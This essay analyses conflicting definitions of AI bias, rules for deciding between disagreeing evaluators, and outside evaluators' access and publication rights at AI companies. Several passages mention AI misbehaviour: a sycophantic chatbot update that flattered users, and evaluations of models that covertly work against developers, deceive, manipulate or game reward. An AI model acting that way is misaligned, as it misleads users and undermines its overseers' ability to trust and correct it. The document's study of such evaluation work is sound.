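| --- | --- | --- |
| Base rate | 50% | 30% |
| Reoffenders | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffenders whom the tool flags | 300 | 180 |
| Everyone whom the tool flags | 500 | 300 |
| Non-reoffenders whom the tool flags | 200 of 500 | 120 of 700 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 17% |

The tool flags the same share of reoffenders in both groups, and a flagged person is equally likely to reoffend in either group. But among people who don't reoffend, those in Group A are more than twice as likely to be flagged as those in Group B.

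The identity follows from the definitions alone, so more data or a better design can't change it. If two groups have different base rates and some of the tool's flags are wrong, PPV, FNR and FPR cannot all be equal across the groups. Equalising the false positive rates only moves the gap to another measure. If the tool flagged 40% of Group B's non-reoffenders while still catching 180 reoffenders, it would wrongly flag 280 people, and only 39% of its flags in Group B would be correct.

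But the identity does not prove that the whole gap in Broward County was unavoidable. If COMPAS had had the same PPV and FNR for both groups as it did for Black defendants, the white false positive rate would have been about 27%. Different base rates account for roughly 17 of the 21 percentage points between the groups, or 15 if the calculation starts from the figures for white defendants. The rest arose because COMPAS missed a larger share of white reoffenders, which Northpointe could at least have tried to fix.

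The identity also doesn't show whether the base rates are right. ProPublica and Northpointe could count only people who faced new charges, and if police watch Black neighbourhoods more closely, the recorded difference in base rates exaggerates the real one. The choice between the measures also depends on a judgement that no formula contains, about how bad it is to jail someone harmless compared with releasing someone who goes on to hurt somebody.

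The same mathematical conflict between measures would arise if the supplier's chatbot guessed which customers were in financial difficulty and one group was in difficulty more often than another. But nobody has proved that the common measures of political even-handedness conflict, and a chatbot could in principle pass them all.

### Three measures of political bias

Three well-known tests of political bias appeared in 2025, each with its own definition.

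OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) treats bias as five faults that can occur in a single reply. The model may dismiss the user's view, amplify it, state political opinions as its own, cover only one side when the user has not asked for that, or decline to answer without a good reason. Anthropic instead compares the two replies to matching requests from people on opposite sides, and looks for similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. It scores refusals and the acknowledgement of opposing views separately.

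Westwood, Grimmer and Hall left the definition of bias to participants. Their group showed people anonymised answers in head-to-head comparisons and asked about partisan slant (Polarization Research Lab, *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*, 2025).

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Westwood, Grimmer and Hall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bias means | Any of five faults in a reply | Unequal treatment of opposing requests | A slant that readers perceive |
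| Test set | About 500 questions: 100 topics, each worded from five political positions | 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics | 30 political questions |
| Judge | GPT-5 thinking | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10,007 Americans, who made 180,126 judgements |
| Systems | Four OpenAI models | Six models from five companies | 24 models from eight companies |
| Main result | GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than earlier ones | Gemini 2.5 Pro 97%, Grok 4 96%, GPT-5 89%, Llama 4 66% | Nearly all models seen as left-leaning, OpenAI's most and Google's least |

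OpenAI's 30% improvement and GPT-5's fifth place in Anthropic's test are compatible, since OpenAI compared its models only with their predecessors. The results for xAI, the company behind Grok, are harder to reconcile. Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, reports that people saw xAI's models as the second most left-leaning. Yet Grok 4 came close to the top for even-handedness in Anthropic's test. The survey came out before Grok 4, so the model may have changed, but the same model could also have produced both results.

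Three hypothetical chatbots for the supplier show how the teams' definitions can lead to different results. One agrees with every user, telling opponents of green levies that they are right to be furious and supporters that the critics are selfish. It could score well on Anthropic's main measure because it treats both sides alike, but OpenAI would penalise it for amplifying each user's stance. The survey's questions take no side, so the chatbot would have no stance to amplify.

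The next chatbot writes an equally good essay for either side on request, but answers "no" when a customer asks whether the government should scrap the levies. It would pass most of Anthropic's pairs, but the survey's readers would probably notice a slant. The last chatbot responds to every request by saying that the issue is complex and people disagree. Readers might well call that neutral, but OpenAI could count it as an unjustified refusal.

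Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes regrading a sample of 250 prompts with GPT-5, using the same rubric Claude had used. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one reply was polite and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked, while Claude marked such pairs as failing. The two graders' results differed most for Llama 4.

### Independent tests in 2026

In June 2026 the Washington Post tested six newer models on the survey's questions, with a different judge. A reporter marked whether each answer gave left-leaning arguments, right-leaning ones or both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* lists the share of answers with only left-leaning arguments as 80% for GPT-5.5, 70% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 43% for Claude Opus 4.8, 40% for Grok 4.3 and 7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

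In its system card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic reported that the model was highly even-handed on the company's own test and acknowledged opposing views more than the earlier models it was compared with. Anthropic told Schaul, who ran the Post's test, that the Post's test did not reflect how most people use its products. Google could not reproduce the one-sided answers, and OpenAI could not replicate the findings.

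Schaul asked every question five times and found the results fairly stable, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The configuration is a more likely one. The Post used the developer interface with a system prompt that limited answers to 30 words, while Anthropic used its public system prompt. Thirty words leave little room for a second argument, though 93% of Gemini's answers included one. Rerunning the questions without the limit would show how much it mattered.

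Even then, the Post's figure and Anthropic's could both be correct. A model can help equally with opposing requests and still take a side when someone asks a short, neutral question. A buyer who wants help writing speeches for any party should look at Anthropic's result, and one who expects customers to ask the chatbot for its opinion should look at the Post's.

OpenAI also estimated in 2025 that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT replies showed any sign of political bias, far below the 80% figure. The gap is partly because most ChatGPT replies have nothing to do with politics. But if 80% of political replies were biased, only about one reply in 8,000 could be political for the overall rate to be 0.01%, and that seems too few. Differences in the model, the settings or the definition must also account for much of the gap.

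The Decoder objects to the Post's definition because on some topics the right-leaning position conflicts with scientific consensus or human rights, so demanding both sides would mean treating facts as relative. Gemini, the most balanced model in the test, was also the only one to offer an argument for using the US military to conquer territory. A team that judged harm instead of balance might have rated that answer Gemini's worst.

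Smaller choices of method can also change bias scores substantially. *Poli-Bias* (2026) compared how models analysed legally equivalent scenarios involving different countries. One Qwen3.5 model rejected the premise for only one of the two countries in 22.3% of pairs, and another did so in 14.2%. Leaving out pairs with refusals or rejected premises substantially lowered both models' bias scores. One team could reasonably exclude such pairs because there is no analysis to compare, and another could count them as the clearest bias in the data.

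*Clash of Languages* (2026) reuses Anthropic's rubric but subtracts one side's refusal score from the other's, which can change whether a model is judged biased. A model that refuses 5% of requests on each side has the same average refusal rate as one that refuses 10% on one side and none on the other, but only the second model favours a side. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) scores tone separately from helpfulness, so a model that helps both sides equally but responds more warmly to one would fail on tone alone.

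*Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) gave eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models a popular political quiz in 300 set-ups. Most leaned towards the libertarian left on average, but the wording of the instructions, the language and the answer format all significantly affected a model's position. In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) tested how models classify the political leaning of news articles. The models often labelled neutral articles left-leaning, and they correctly identified 19.2% of far-left content but only 2.0% of far-right content. None of the three tests from 2025 would have detected these errors, because none of them involved classification.

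Google's models nevertheless did well by several definitions of bias. They had the highest even-handedness score in Anthropic's test, the least perceived slant in the survey and the most two-sided answers in the Post's test. The three tests used different versions of Gemini, so the agreement is loose, but it suggests these definitions conflict less in practice than they could.

### The outside evaluation of LinkedIn

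LinkedIn Talent Search ranks LinkedIn's members for recruiters. *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (2019) describes how the company adjusted these rankings for fairness, so that women and men would appear near the top in about the same proportions as among all the members who matched the search.

LinkedIn measured the adjustment's success with a metric called MinSkew. To calculate it, the company divided each group's share of the top results by its share of all matching candidates, took the logarithm, and kept the lowest result for any group. Zero means parity. LinkedIn reported that the adjustment improved the average MinSkew for the top 100 results from −0.259 to −0.011, which means the worse-off group went from about 77% of its expected share to about 99%.

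Behzad, Devic and colleagues (2025) checked this from outside the company in *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search*. Without telling LinkedIn, they used Recruiter Lite, a limited version of LinkedIn Recruiter that costs $170 a month, to collect rankings of about 26,000 candidates from 78 searches. They inferred gender from first names, and these inferences matched their manual labels 95% of the time. Their labels for race were much less reliable, so their main analysis covers gender.

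In nearly every search for which the researchers could retrieve the full list, women were under-represented among the first 25 results, but the gap had mostly disappeared by about the hundredth result. To compare MinSkew with LinkedIn's benchmark of −0.011, they used 12 searches in which they could see almost every candidate. MinSkew was significantly worse than the benchmark at each cut-off they tested, from the top 25 to the top 100.

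That significance test is weaker evidence than it looks. With two groups, one falls below its expected share whenever the other rises above it, so any imbalance makes MinSkew negative, whichever group is underrepresented. A random ranking would probably have missed the benchmark too. The direction of the gap is harder to dismiss because women were consistently the lower group, and they stayed well below parity at the very top after the researchers subtracted the imbalance unavoidable in short lists.

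Behzad and colleagues also repeated searches over five days, a test that LinkedIn's public reports do not cover. Women dropped out of the top 25 and top 50 about 7 percentage points more often than men.

The researchers took the shrinking gap further down the list as a sign that LinkedIn does adjust its rankings. This would partly corroborate the company's account, but the support is weak because a group's share of the first results must approach its share of the whole list as more results are counted. Differences in configuration also weaken the comparison with the benchmark. The LinkedIn figure dates from 2019, while the researchers collected their data in 2025 through a product that shows only people within three connections of the user.

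LinkedIn's definition had also changed. Quiñonero-Candela, Jain and colleagues explain in *Disentangling and Operationalizing AI Fairness at LinkedIn* (2023) that the company's default standard for AI that allocates scarce opportunities is predictive parity. Candidates with the same score should be equally likely to turn out qualified, whatever their group, which is close to Northpointe's standard. Under predictive parity, a list of 80 men and 20 women can be fair if women make up 20% of the qualified people. LinkedIn treats re-ranking to match group proportions as separate work on its products.

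Outsiders can't test predictive parity on Talent Search because they see neither the scores nor how candidates turned out. LinkedIn's AI could meet the company's 2023 standard while its results pages still under-represented women at the top. Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues admit that their "conscious choice" may only maintain the status quo and may even harm under-represented groups.

### Who should settle a dispute about values

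The supplier should first check whether one reply could satisfy both of its teams. For example, the chatbot might give a customer a few more days to pay and add one optional line about free debt advice, which the internal team may not find insulting. If no reply satisfies both teams, somebody has to decide which definition counts, and there are four main views on how to decide.

One view is that the company should choose a definition and justify it. This gives developers a clear target and lets outsiders compare results from year to year. LinkedIn takes this approach, although Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues say that the engineers who build the AI should not make such trade-offs. But a company can usually find a respectable definition that its product already meets. Northpointe's definition was defensible, and by that definition its product was not biased. Choosing the definition before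 anyone has seen results removes much of the temptation to pick a convenient one, but it does not help the people whom a different definition would have protected.

Teams can report several measures so that none is hidden. Anthropic publishes three, and Sakhawat and colleagues argue that evaluations along a single axis are insufficient. But the chatbot still has to answer the customer who cannot pay, and reporting more measures does not settle what it should say. Where an identity like Chouldechova's applies, every imperfect system will fail at least one measure, so critics and defenders can each cite the result that supports their view.

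The survey by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall comes closest to letting affected people decide. This is appealing when the criterion is how a reply comes across, because customers know best whether they felt insulted. But Hall points out that what users think is neutral may be false, and that some matters of fact or principle may need to outweigh their perceptions. Users also liked the sycophantic GPT-4o update. And affected people disagree with one another. Harmless defendants and future victims of crime both had a stake in COMPAS, but would have wanted it to avoid different errors.

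The last option is for a public authority to set the definition. Elected governments and courts have a better claim than a company to make rules that bind everyone, and a common rule stops companies from choosing whichever measure suits them. But the rule may fit badly because whoever writes it cannot foresee every use. Raman and colleagues give the example of a rule that each group's selection rate must be at least 80% of any other group's. In the invented example above, 50% of Group A and 70% of Group B avoid a flag, a ratio of 71%, so the tool would break that rule even though its flags are equally reliable in both groups. Raman and colleagues would instead specify processes, such as disclosure and rigorous testing, and let people who know the context define a fair outcome.

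A more serious objection applies to political bias, because the authority defining it may have a side in the dispute. President Trump signed an order saying that AI models must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools". Hall notes in *AI's Political Architecture* that the administration has not yet explained how to define or measure ideological bias, or how to avoid sliding into censorship. Green levies are government policy, so a ministry that defined even-handedness for the supplier would be setting the rules for criticism of its own government. The ministry has much less at stake in whether a chatbot mentions free debt advice, so the supplier's two teams could reasonably accept an official rule on that.

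## How to decide and what to publish while a disagreement stands

The electricity supplier may have to decide whether to launch its chatbot before anyone settles what counts as acceptable advice. Its internal team rejected 4% of the replies about paying bills, and its independent team rejected 11%. Suppose the board had said beforehand that it would launch if the rejection rate was 8% or lower. Only the internal team's result meets that limit, so the board needs a rule for reaching one decision from the two results.

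### Four ways to decide

The board could quickly average the two figures, get 7.5% and launch, but 7.5% is not the failure rate for any rubric or mix of customers that either team would defend.

It could instead act on the worse result, 11%, and delay. Giving each team a veto usually has the same effect, but a team with a veto can also block a launch over a concern that no score captures. OpenAI's testers lacked that power when the sycophantic GPT-4o update felt off to them. The block also lasts until that team is satisfied, whereas a delay based on the worse score ends when a new version reaches 8%.

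The remaining option is an adjudicator, a third party who examines the disputed replies and whose ruling both teams agree in advance to accept.

To compare these rules, suppose again that each team's test passes 90% of acceptable chatbots and 30% of unacceptable ones. The adjudicator is equally accurate and makes mistakes unrelated to either team's. The table covers 100 acceptable and 100 unacceptable chatbots, with the same two degrees of overlap between the teams' mistakes as before. For the averaging row, suppose also that scores follow a bell curve.

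| Rule | Acceptable chatbots delayed | Unacceptable ones launched, unrelated mistakes | Unacceptable ones launched, mostly shared mistakes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Internal team decides alone | 10 | 30 | 30 |
| Average the scores | 4 | 23 | 30 |
| Act on the worse result, or let either team veto | 19 | 9 | 24 |
| Adjudicator settles disputes | 3 | 22 | 28 |
| Launch if either team approves | 1 | 51 | 36 |

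A veto stops the most bad chatbots but delays nearly one in five good ones. Averaging and adjudication cause far fewer needless delays but let more bad chatbots through. A company that commissions two evaluations and acts on whichever it prefers is in practice following the rule in the bottom row, which no careful board would openly adopt.

Even a perfect adjudicator would let through nine bad chatbots, or 24 if the teams mostly share their mistakes, because a chatbot that both teams approve never reaches adjudication. The supplier should therefore mix the disputed replies with a random sample of those both teams accepted, and remove the teams' verdicts so that the adjudicator can't tell which are which.

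An adjudicator also needs the right standing for the question in dispute. A debt adviser can judge whether a reply is likely to leave a customer worse off. But the adviser's view on whether the company should risk insulting some customers to help others is just a third opinion, unless the board has agreed to be bound by it.

### How people can game the rules

Averaging is the easiest rule to game. If the internal team added 500 simple questions that the chatbot answered perfectly, the failure rate the team measured would drop from 4% to 2% and the average from 7.5% to 6.5%, with no change to the chatbot.

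Padding one test achieves nothing when the board acts on the worse result. A company that wants to launch would gain more by hiring a lenient second team or giving a strict one a very narrow scope. If the second team has a veto, the company could also let it know that using the veto would end the contract. Because the team bears none of the cost of a delay, it may block a launch out of caution or to win an unrelated argument. Requiring written reasons and transcripts with every veto restrains both sides somewhat.

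Whoever writes the adjudicator's question can influence the ruling. An adjudicator asked "Could this reply harm the customer?" can rule differently on the same transcript than one asked "Is this the best reply we could give?" A company could also refer only the disputes it expects to win. Both teams should agree on the question before they test, and every disputed reply should go to the adjudicator automatically.

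A company can get around all of these rules by commissioning several evaluators and citing only the most favourable report. Suppose it hires five, each of whom would pass an unacceptable chatbot 30% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that at least one passes an unacceptable chatbot is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. An acceptable chatbot is almost certain to get at least one pass. A customer who initially thought the chatbot 50% likely to be acceptable should therefore raise that probability to only about 55% after seeing the favourable report. If the company had hired only that evaluator, the customer could have raised it to 75%.

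The remedy is to register each evaluation before it starts and publish the full list, including any the company cancelled. Developers of leading models can still choose their evaluators. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to the British government's institute. A public register would at least make such choices visible, though this one isn't evidence that Anthropic wanted a more lenient evaluator.

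### The cost of waiting and the cost of launching

None of these rules takes account of how bad each mistake would be. Suppose a needless delay costs 1 unit and launching an unacceptable chatbot costs 10. If p is the probability that the chatbot is unacceptable, launching has an expected cost of 10p. Delaying has an expected cost of 1 − p, because the delay is needless only if the chatbot is acceptable. Delay is cheaper when

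10p > 1 − p

which means when p is above 1/11, or about 9%. If the delay costs 1 unit whether or not it was needed, the threshold is exactly 10%.

The board can therefore have good reason to delay even if it thinks the independent team is probably wrong. Suppose that 900 of every 1,000 chatbots that reach this stage are acceptable. If the teams have the pass rates above and their mistakes are unrelated, the internal team will pass, and the independent team will fail, 81 acceptable chatbots and 21 unacceptable ones. The independent team is right about only 21 of these 102 chatbots, or about 21%. Even so, launching one of them has an expected loss of 2.1 units, compared with 0.8 for delaying it.

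The board should instead launch the chatbot if the teams mostly share their mistakes. Of 1,000 chatbots, only six unacceptable ones would then get this pair of results, alongside the same 81 acceptable ones, so the probability that this one is unacceptable is about 7%. A standing veto would also be worse than letting the internal team decide alone. It would needlessly delay 81 more acceptable chatbots, a loss of 81 units, and stop six more unacceptable ones, preventing a loss of 60. If the teams' mistakes were unrelated, the veto would stop 21 more unacceptable chatbots and prevent a loss of 210.

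The result also depends on what share of the chatbots that reach this stage are acceptable. If only half were acceptable and the two teams' mistakes were unrelated, a chatbot that both teams approved would still have a 10% chance of being unacceptable, and the board should not launch it.

The ratio of costs is a value judgement. At 3 to 1 the threshold rises to 25%, and at 100 to 1 it falls to about 1%, so anyone who can choose the ratio after seeing the results can get whichever answer they want. The board should fix it beforehand and include harms that do not appear in the company's accounts. Bad advice mainly hurts customers in debt, but delay also hurts some customers, such as those who face another month of telephone queues.

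### When weak alarms could stop everything

A board that delays whenever the risk of a serious problem exceeds 9% might never launch anything. If ten teams test an acceptable chatbot and each wrongly rejects 10% of acceptable ones, there is a 65% chance that at least one will object. A rival or a campaigner could also stop a launch just by persuading the board that the risk is above 9%.

The threshold applies to the probability after the board has considered all the evidence. If the teams' mistakes are unrelated, nine passes and one failure would leave the risk far below 1%. But if one team has a transcript in which the chatbot tells a customer in arrears to ignore a court letter, passes from the nine other teams do not change the fact that it gave that advice.

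The board can also track how often each team's earlier alarms proved right. If only one in 20 did, the board should give the next alarm about a 5% chance of being right, which is below the threshold, unless it comes with better evidence. A new team has no such record, so the board has to judge its first few alarms by their transcripts.

Delay is also more useful when it produces information. Suppose three debt advisers could settle the matter in a week, for a loss of 0.1 units. That is less than the expected loss from launching, which is 0.7 units even at a 7% risk. A delay should have an end date and a named check that will be finished by then, because otherwise it can become a way of cancelling the product without saying so.

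The supplier could also launch the chatbot only for questions about bills and tariffs, and transfer customers to a member of staff if they mention being unable to pay. The two teams nearly agreed about routine questions, so this would avoid most of the disputed risk.

A harder problem arises if the teams agree about what each reply contains and disagree only about whether it must mention free debt advice. Then there is no hidden fact with a 21% chance of being true, and the board has to choose a standard. It can still compare the harm each wrong choice would do. An unwanted line about debt advice irritates some customers, while a missing one may leave somebody without help they didn't know about. That comparison favours including the line, but it rests on values and does not prove that the independent team measured better.

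### A record of the disagreement

Whatever the board decides, it should write down enough for somebody else to reopen the question. In the supplier's case the record could fit on one page.

| Entry | What the supplier writes |
| --- | --- |
| Claim | Customers who write about paying their bills get acceptable advice |
| Results | Internal team: 20 of 500 replies unacceptable (4%). Independent team: 44 of 400 (11%) |
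| Configuration | Model version, system prompt and safeguards. The independent grader rejected 46 replies from one team's copy and 41 from the other's |
| Definitions | Both rubrics in full. Only the independent one requires a mention of free debt advice |
| Checks | Chance is a very unlikely cause. Prompts account for about 3.75 points of the gap and graders for 3.25, with wide margins |
| Unexplained | How customers who cannot pay react to an unrequested referral |
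| Decision | Launch for routine questions and send customers who cannot pay to staff. Names, date, reasons and the cost ratio |
| Dissent | The internal team's objection, in its own words |
| What would reopen it | A change of model, the results of interviews with 30 customers in arrears, or a complaint that fits the disputed pattern |

Outsiders most need the configurations and definitions, because without them they will probably assume that one team made a mistake. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) treats the test suite, thresholds and grading logic as part of the evidence that a system complies with its rules, and argues that auditors should be able to inspect them. *Audit Cards* (2025) identifies the lack of reporting standards as a barrier to transparency and proposes a card on which auditors would document the context of their work.

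METR, a nonprofit evaluator, has published something close to this record. It reviewed a section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which argued that Claude automating research posed very little risk of catastrophe. Because Anthropic was planning changes to the report, METR (2026) published both its original review and an updated one, with an appendix on the differences. It committed to publishing a further update if the final changes materially affected its opinions, and it recommended the original review to readers because that review covered the report as METR first received it. If a company publishes only the final agreed version, readers can't see that there was a disagreement.

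METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also lists the non-public evidence behind it, including five passages missing from the public report, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. Readers can't see this material, but they know roughly where METR relied on it.

The record should also include the reasons for rejecting advice. OpenAI did this on a small scale when outside assessors reviewed its methods for estimating how dangerous malicious users could make its open-weight model gpt-oss. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company recorded which of their recommendations it adopted and explained why it did not adopt the others.

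The supplier should be equally open on its website. It could say that 4% of replies failed by one standard and 11% by another, that the stricter test included more customers who could not pay, and that the company has not settled whether every such customer should hear about debt advice. Advertising that 96% of replies are acceptable while leaving out the other result would be misleading.

### Who may publish what

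A record helps outsiders only if the independent team has the right to publish it. Until recently, developers tightly controlled what evaluators could publish. Contract excerpts in OpenAI's 2025 post required evaluators to get written approval before publishing anything and made the contract terms confidential. METR also needed permission to publish under its older arrangement with Anthropic. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review, that it made no redactions, and that they changed none of their conclusions.

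The terms became more generous in autumn 2026. On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had given a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the six METR staff can publish their conclusions without an Anthropic veto. Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators.

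OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on November 16, with agreements covering four organisations. The organisations publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Particular terms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from Anthropic's models | No veto, but Anthropic can require some redactions |
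| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Two public reports. OpenAI must attest to what staff say, or Apollo must establish it independently |
| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and probably its monitoring systems | METR sets priorities within the agreed run and access |
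| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a good score without doing the task properly) | No published results on models that only OpenAI's staff can use |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience, with some public findings |

Apollo's terms with OpenAI address the risk that a company will hide bad news. According to Apollo's statement, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. If OpenAI declines to attest to something an employee said, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes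 Apollo's right to explain its conditions publicly as essential.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a similar safeguard. Transluce will report which access it asked for, what OpenAI declined and how that affected the conclusions. It can take disputes about access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive an unredacted copy of the findings. A supplier could easily copy that arrangement by sending the independent team's full report to management and the board's audit committee at the same time.

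### Redaction and narrow scope in practice

Evaluators who can publish their conclusions may still be unable to publish the evidence for them. In November 2026, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR could publish this partial disagreement and disclose whether its findings depended significantly on redacted material.

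A companion assessment estimated how much faster Anthropic was improving its models. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic wrote in its public report that AI sped up its research by less than a factor of 2, but wrote in the private version that a factor above 2 was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

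Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. METR noted that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Cotra (2026) had warned about this in September in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. She argued that nobody can develop safety standards from opaque judgement, since there are no settled methods for measuring these risks.

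Methods for judging bias are no more settled, but companies have a much weaker case for keeping bias evaluations secret. A chatbot's replies about green levies, for example, would not help a rival train a better model. Apart from customers' personal details and prompts reserved for later tests, the supplier could publish nearly everything.

A narrow scope can limit a report more than redaction does. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026), published on December 4, reports that Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. The dispute is only days old and the pilot will last four months, so it is too early to know what Apollo will be able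 to conclude. But the public has already heard about the limits on Apollo's work because Apollo has the right to describe them.

Evaluators' access to staff is also disputed. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them. Access to Slack could matter for subjective criteria too, since OpenAI staff reportedly discussed their doubts about the GPT-4o update there.

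### The gap for bias and user experience

These agreements barely address the criteria the supplier cares about. None of OpenAI's four agreements covers political bias or whether people find a chatbot pleasant and useful. Transluce's work on manipulation comes closest, because flattering people to win their approval could count as manipulation, but Transluce will examine OpenAI's tests for such behaviour, not users' experience of ChatGPT. METR's published work at Anthropic concerns catastrophic risk.

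An outsider who tests a public chatbot for bias therefore has none of these rights, but is also free from most of the restrictions. The Washington Post did not need approval to publish its test of political answers. Researchers who try to break a model's safeguards are in a weaker position because, according to Stanford HAI, the university's institute for AI research, leading AI companies could ban them or take legal action against them under their terms of service. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed a letter calling for a safe harbour, a promise not to punish good-faith testing.

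A safe harbour would protect the tester without requiring the company to answer. When the Post published its results, Google and OpenAI said they could not reproduce them, and there was no agreed procedure for finding out why.

### Whether companies act on outside findings

In November 2026 the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* looked at what happens after outsiders report a problem. Casper, Singh and colleagues collected 449 evaluation reports on leading AI models, published between March 2023 and August 2026 by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations. Of the 1,120 distinct findings, they classified 211 as bad news about a particular model or developer that might indicate a credible hazard under developers' own safety frameworks.

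Of the 211 findings, 179 met the researchers' criteria for significant risk. For 154 of those 179 (86%), they found no specific and proportionate public response from the company. A response counted only if it was a concrete measure, such as a model change, a new safeguard or an access restriction, and the company publicly connected it to the finding. Governments or other policymakers took up 40 of the 211 findings, but only one case led to binding action.

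I think the 86% means that the public usually can't tell whether an outside warning changed anything. Companies did not necessarily ignore 86% of the warnings, since a developer that quietly fixed a fault, or announced the fix without crediting the outsider, would count as not having responded. A developer might also have found the problem first, or had good reason to think the outsider was wrong. The researchers had to judge which findings were significant and which responses were proportionate, so another team could get a different percentage. They also selected hazards that appear in frontier safety frameworks, so we can infer little from the figure about complaints of bias or poor user experience.

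The researchers compared AI evaluation with oversight of food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommended formal mechanisms for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up. A duty to respond would be the easiest of these to apply to bias. A company could accept a finding, reject it with reasons or declare it unresolved, and the public could examine whichever answer it gave.

AVERI wants outside auditors to examine how a company makes safety decisions as well as the products it releases. These auditors could ask why a board overrode a dissenting team, which testing the chatbot alone can't reveal. AVERI proposes four levels of assurance, with higher levels giving more confidence in the findings. It recommends the lowest level as a baseline for frontier AI generally and the second-lowest as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. But it designed the scheme for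 safety and security claims at frontier developers, and an electricity supplier would need a much lighter audit.

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) is about how to ensure outside evaluators' results are useful now that companies have promised them access. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, has likewise argued that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. For a disputed bias result, repeatability may matter more than access, because an outsider with the prompts, the rubric and the replies can check much of the supplier's disagreement without inside access.
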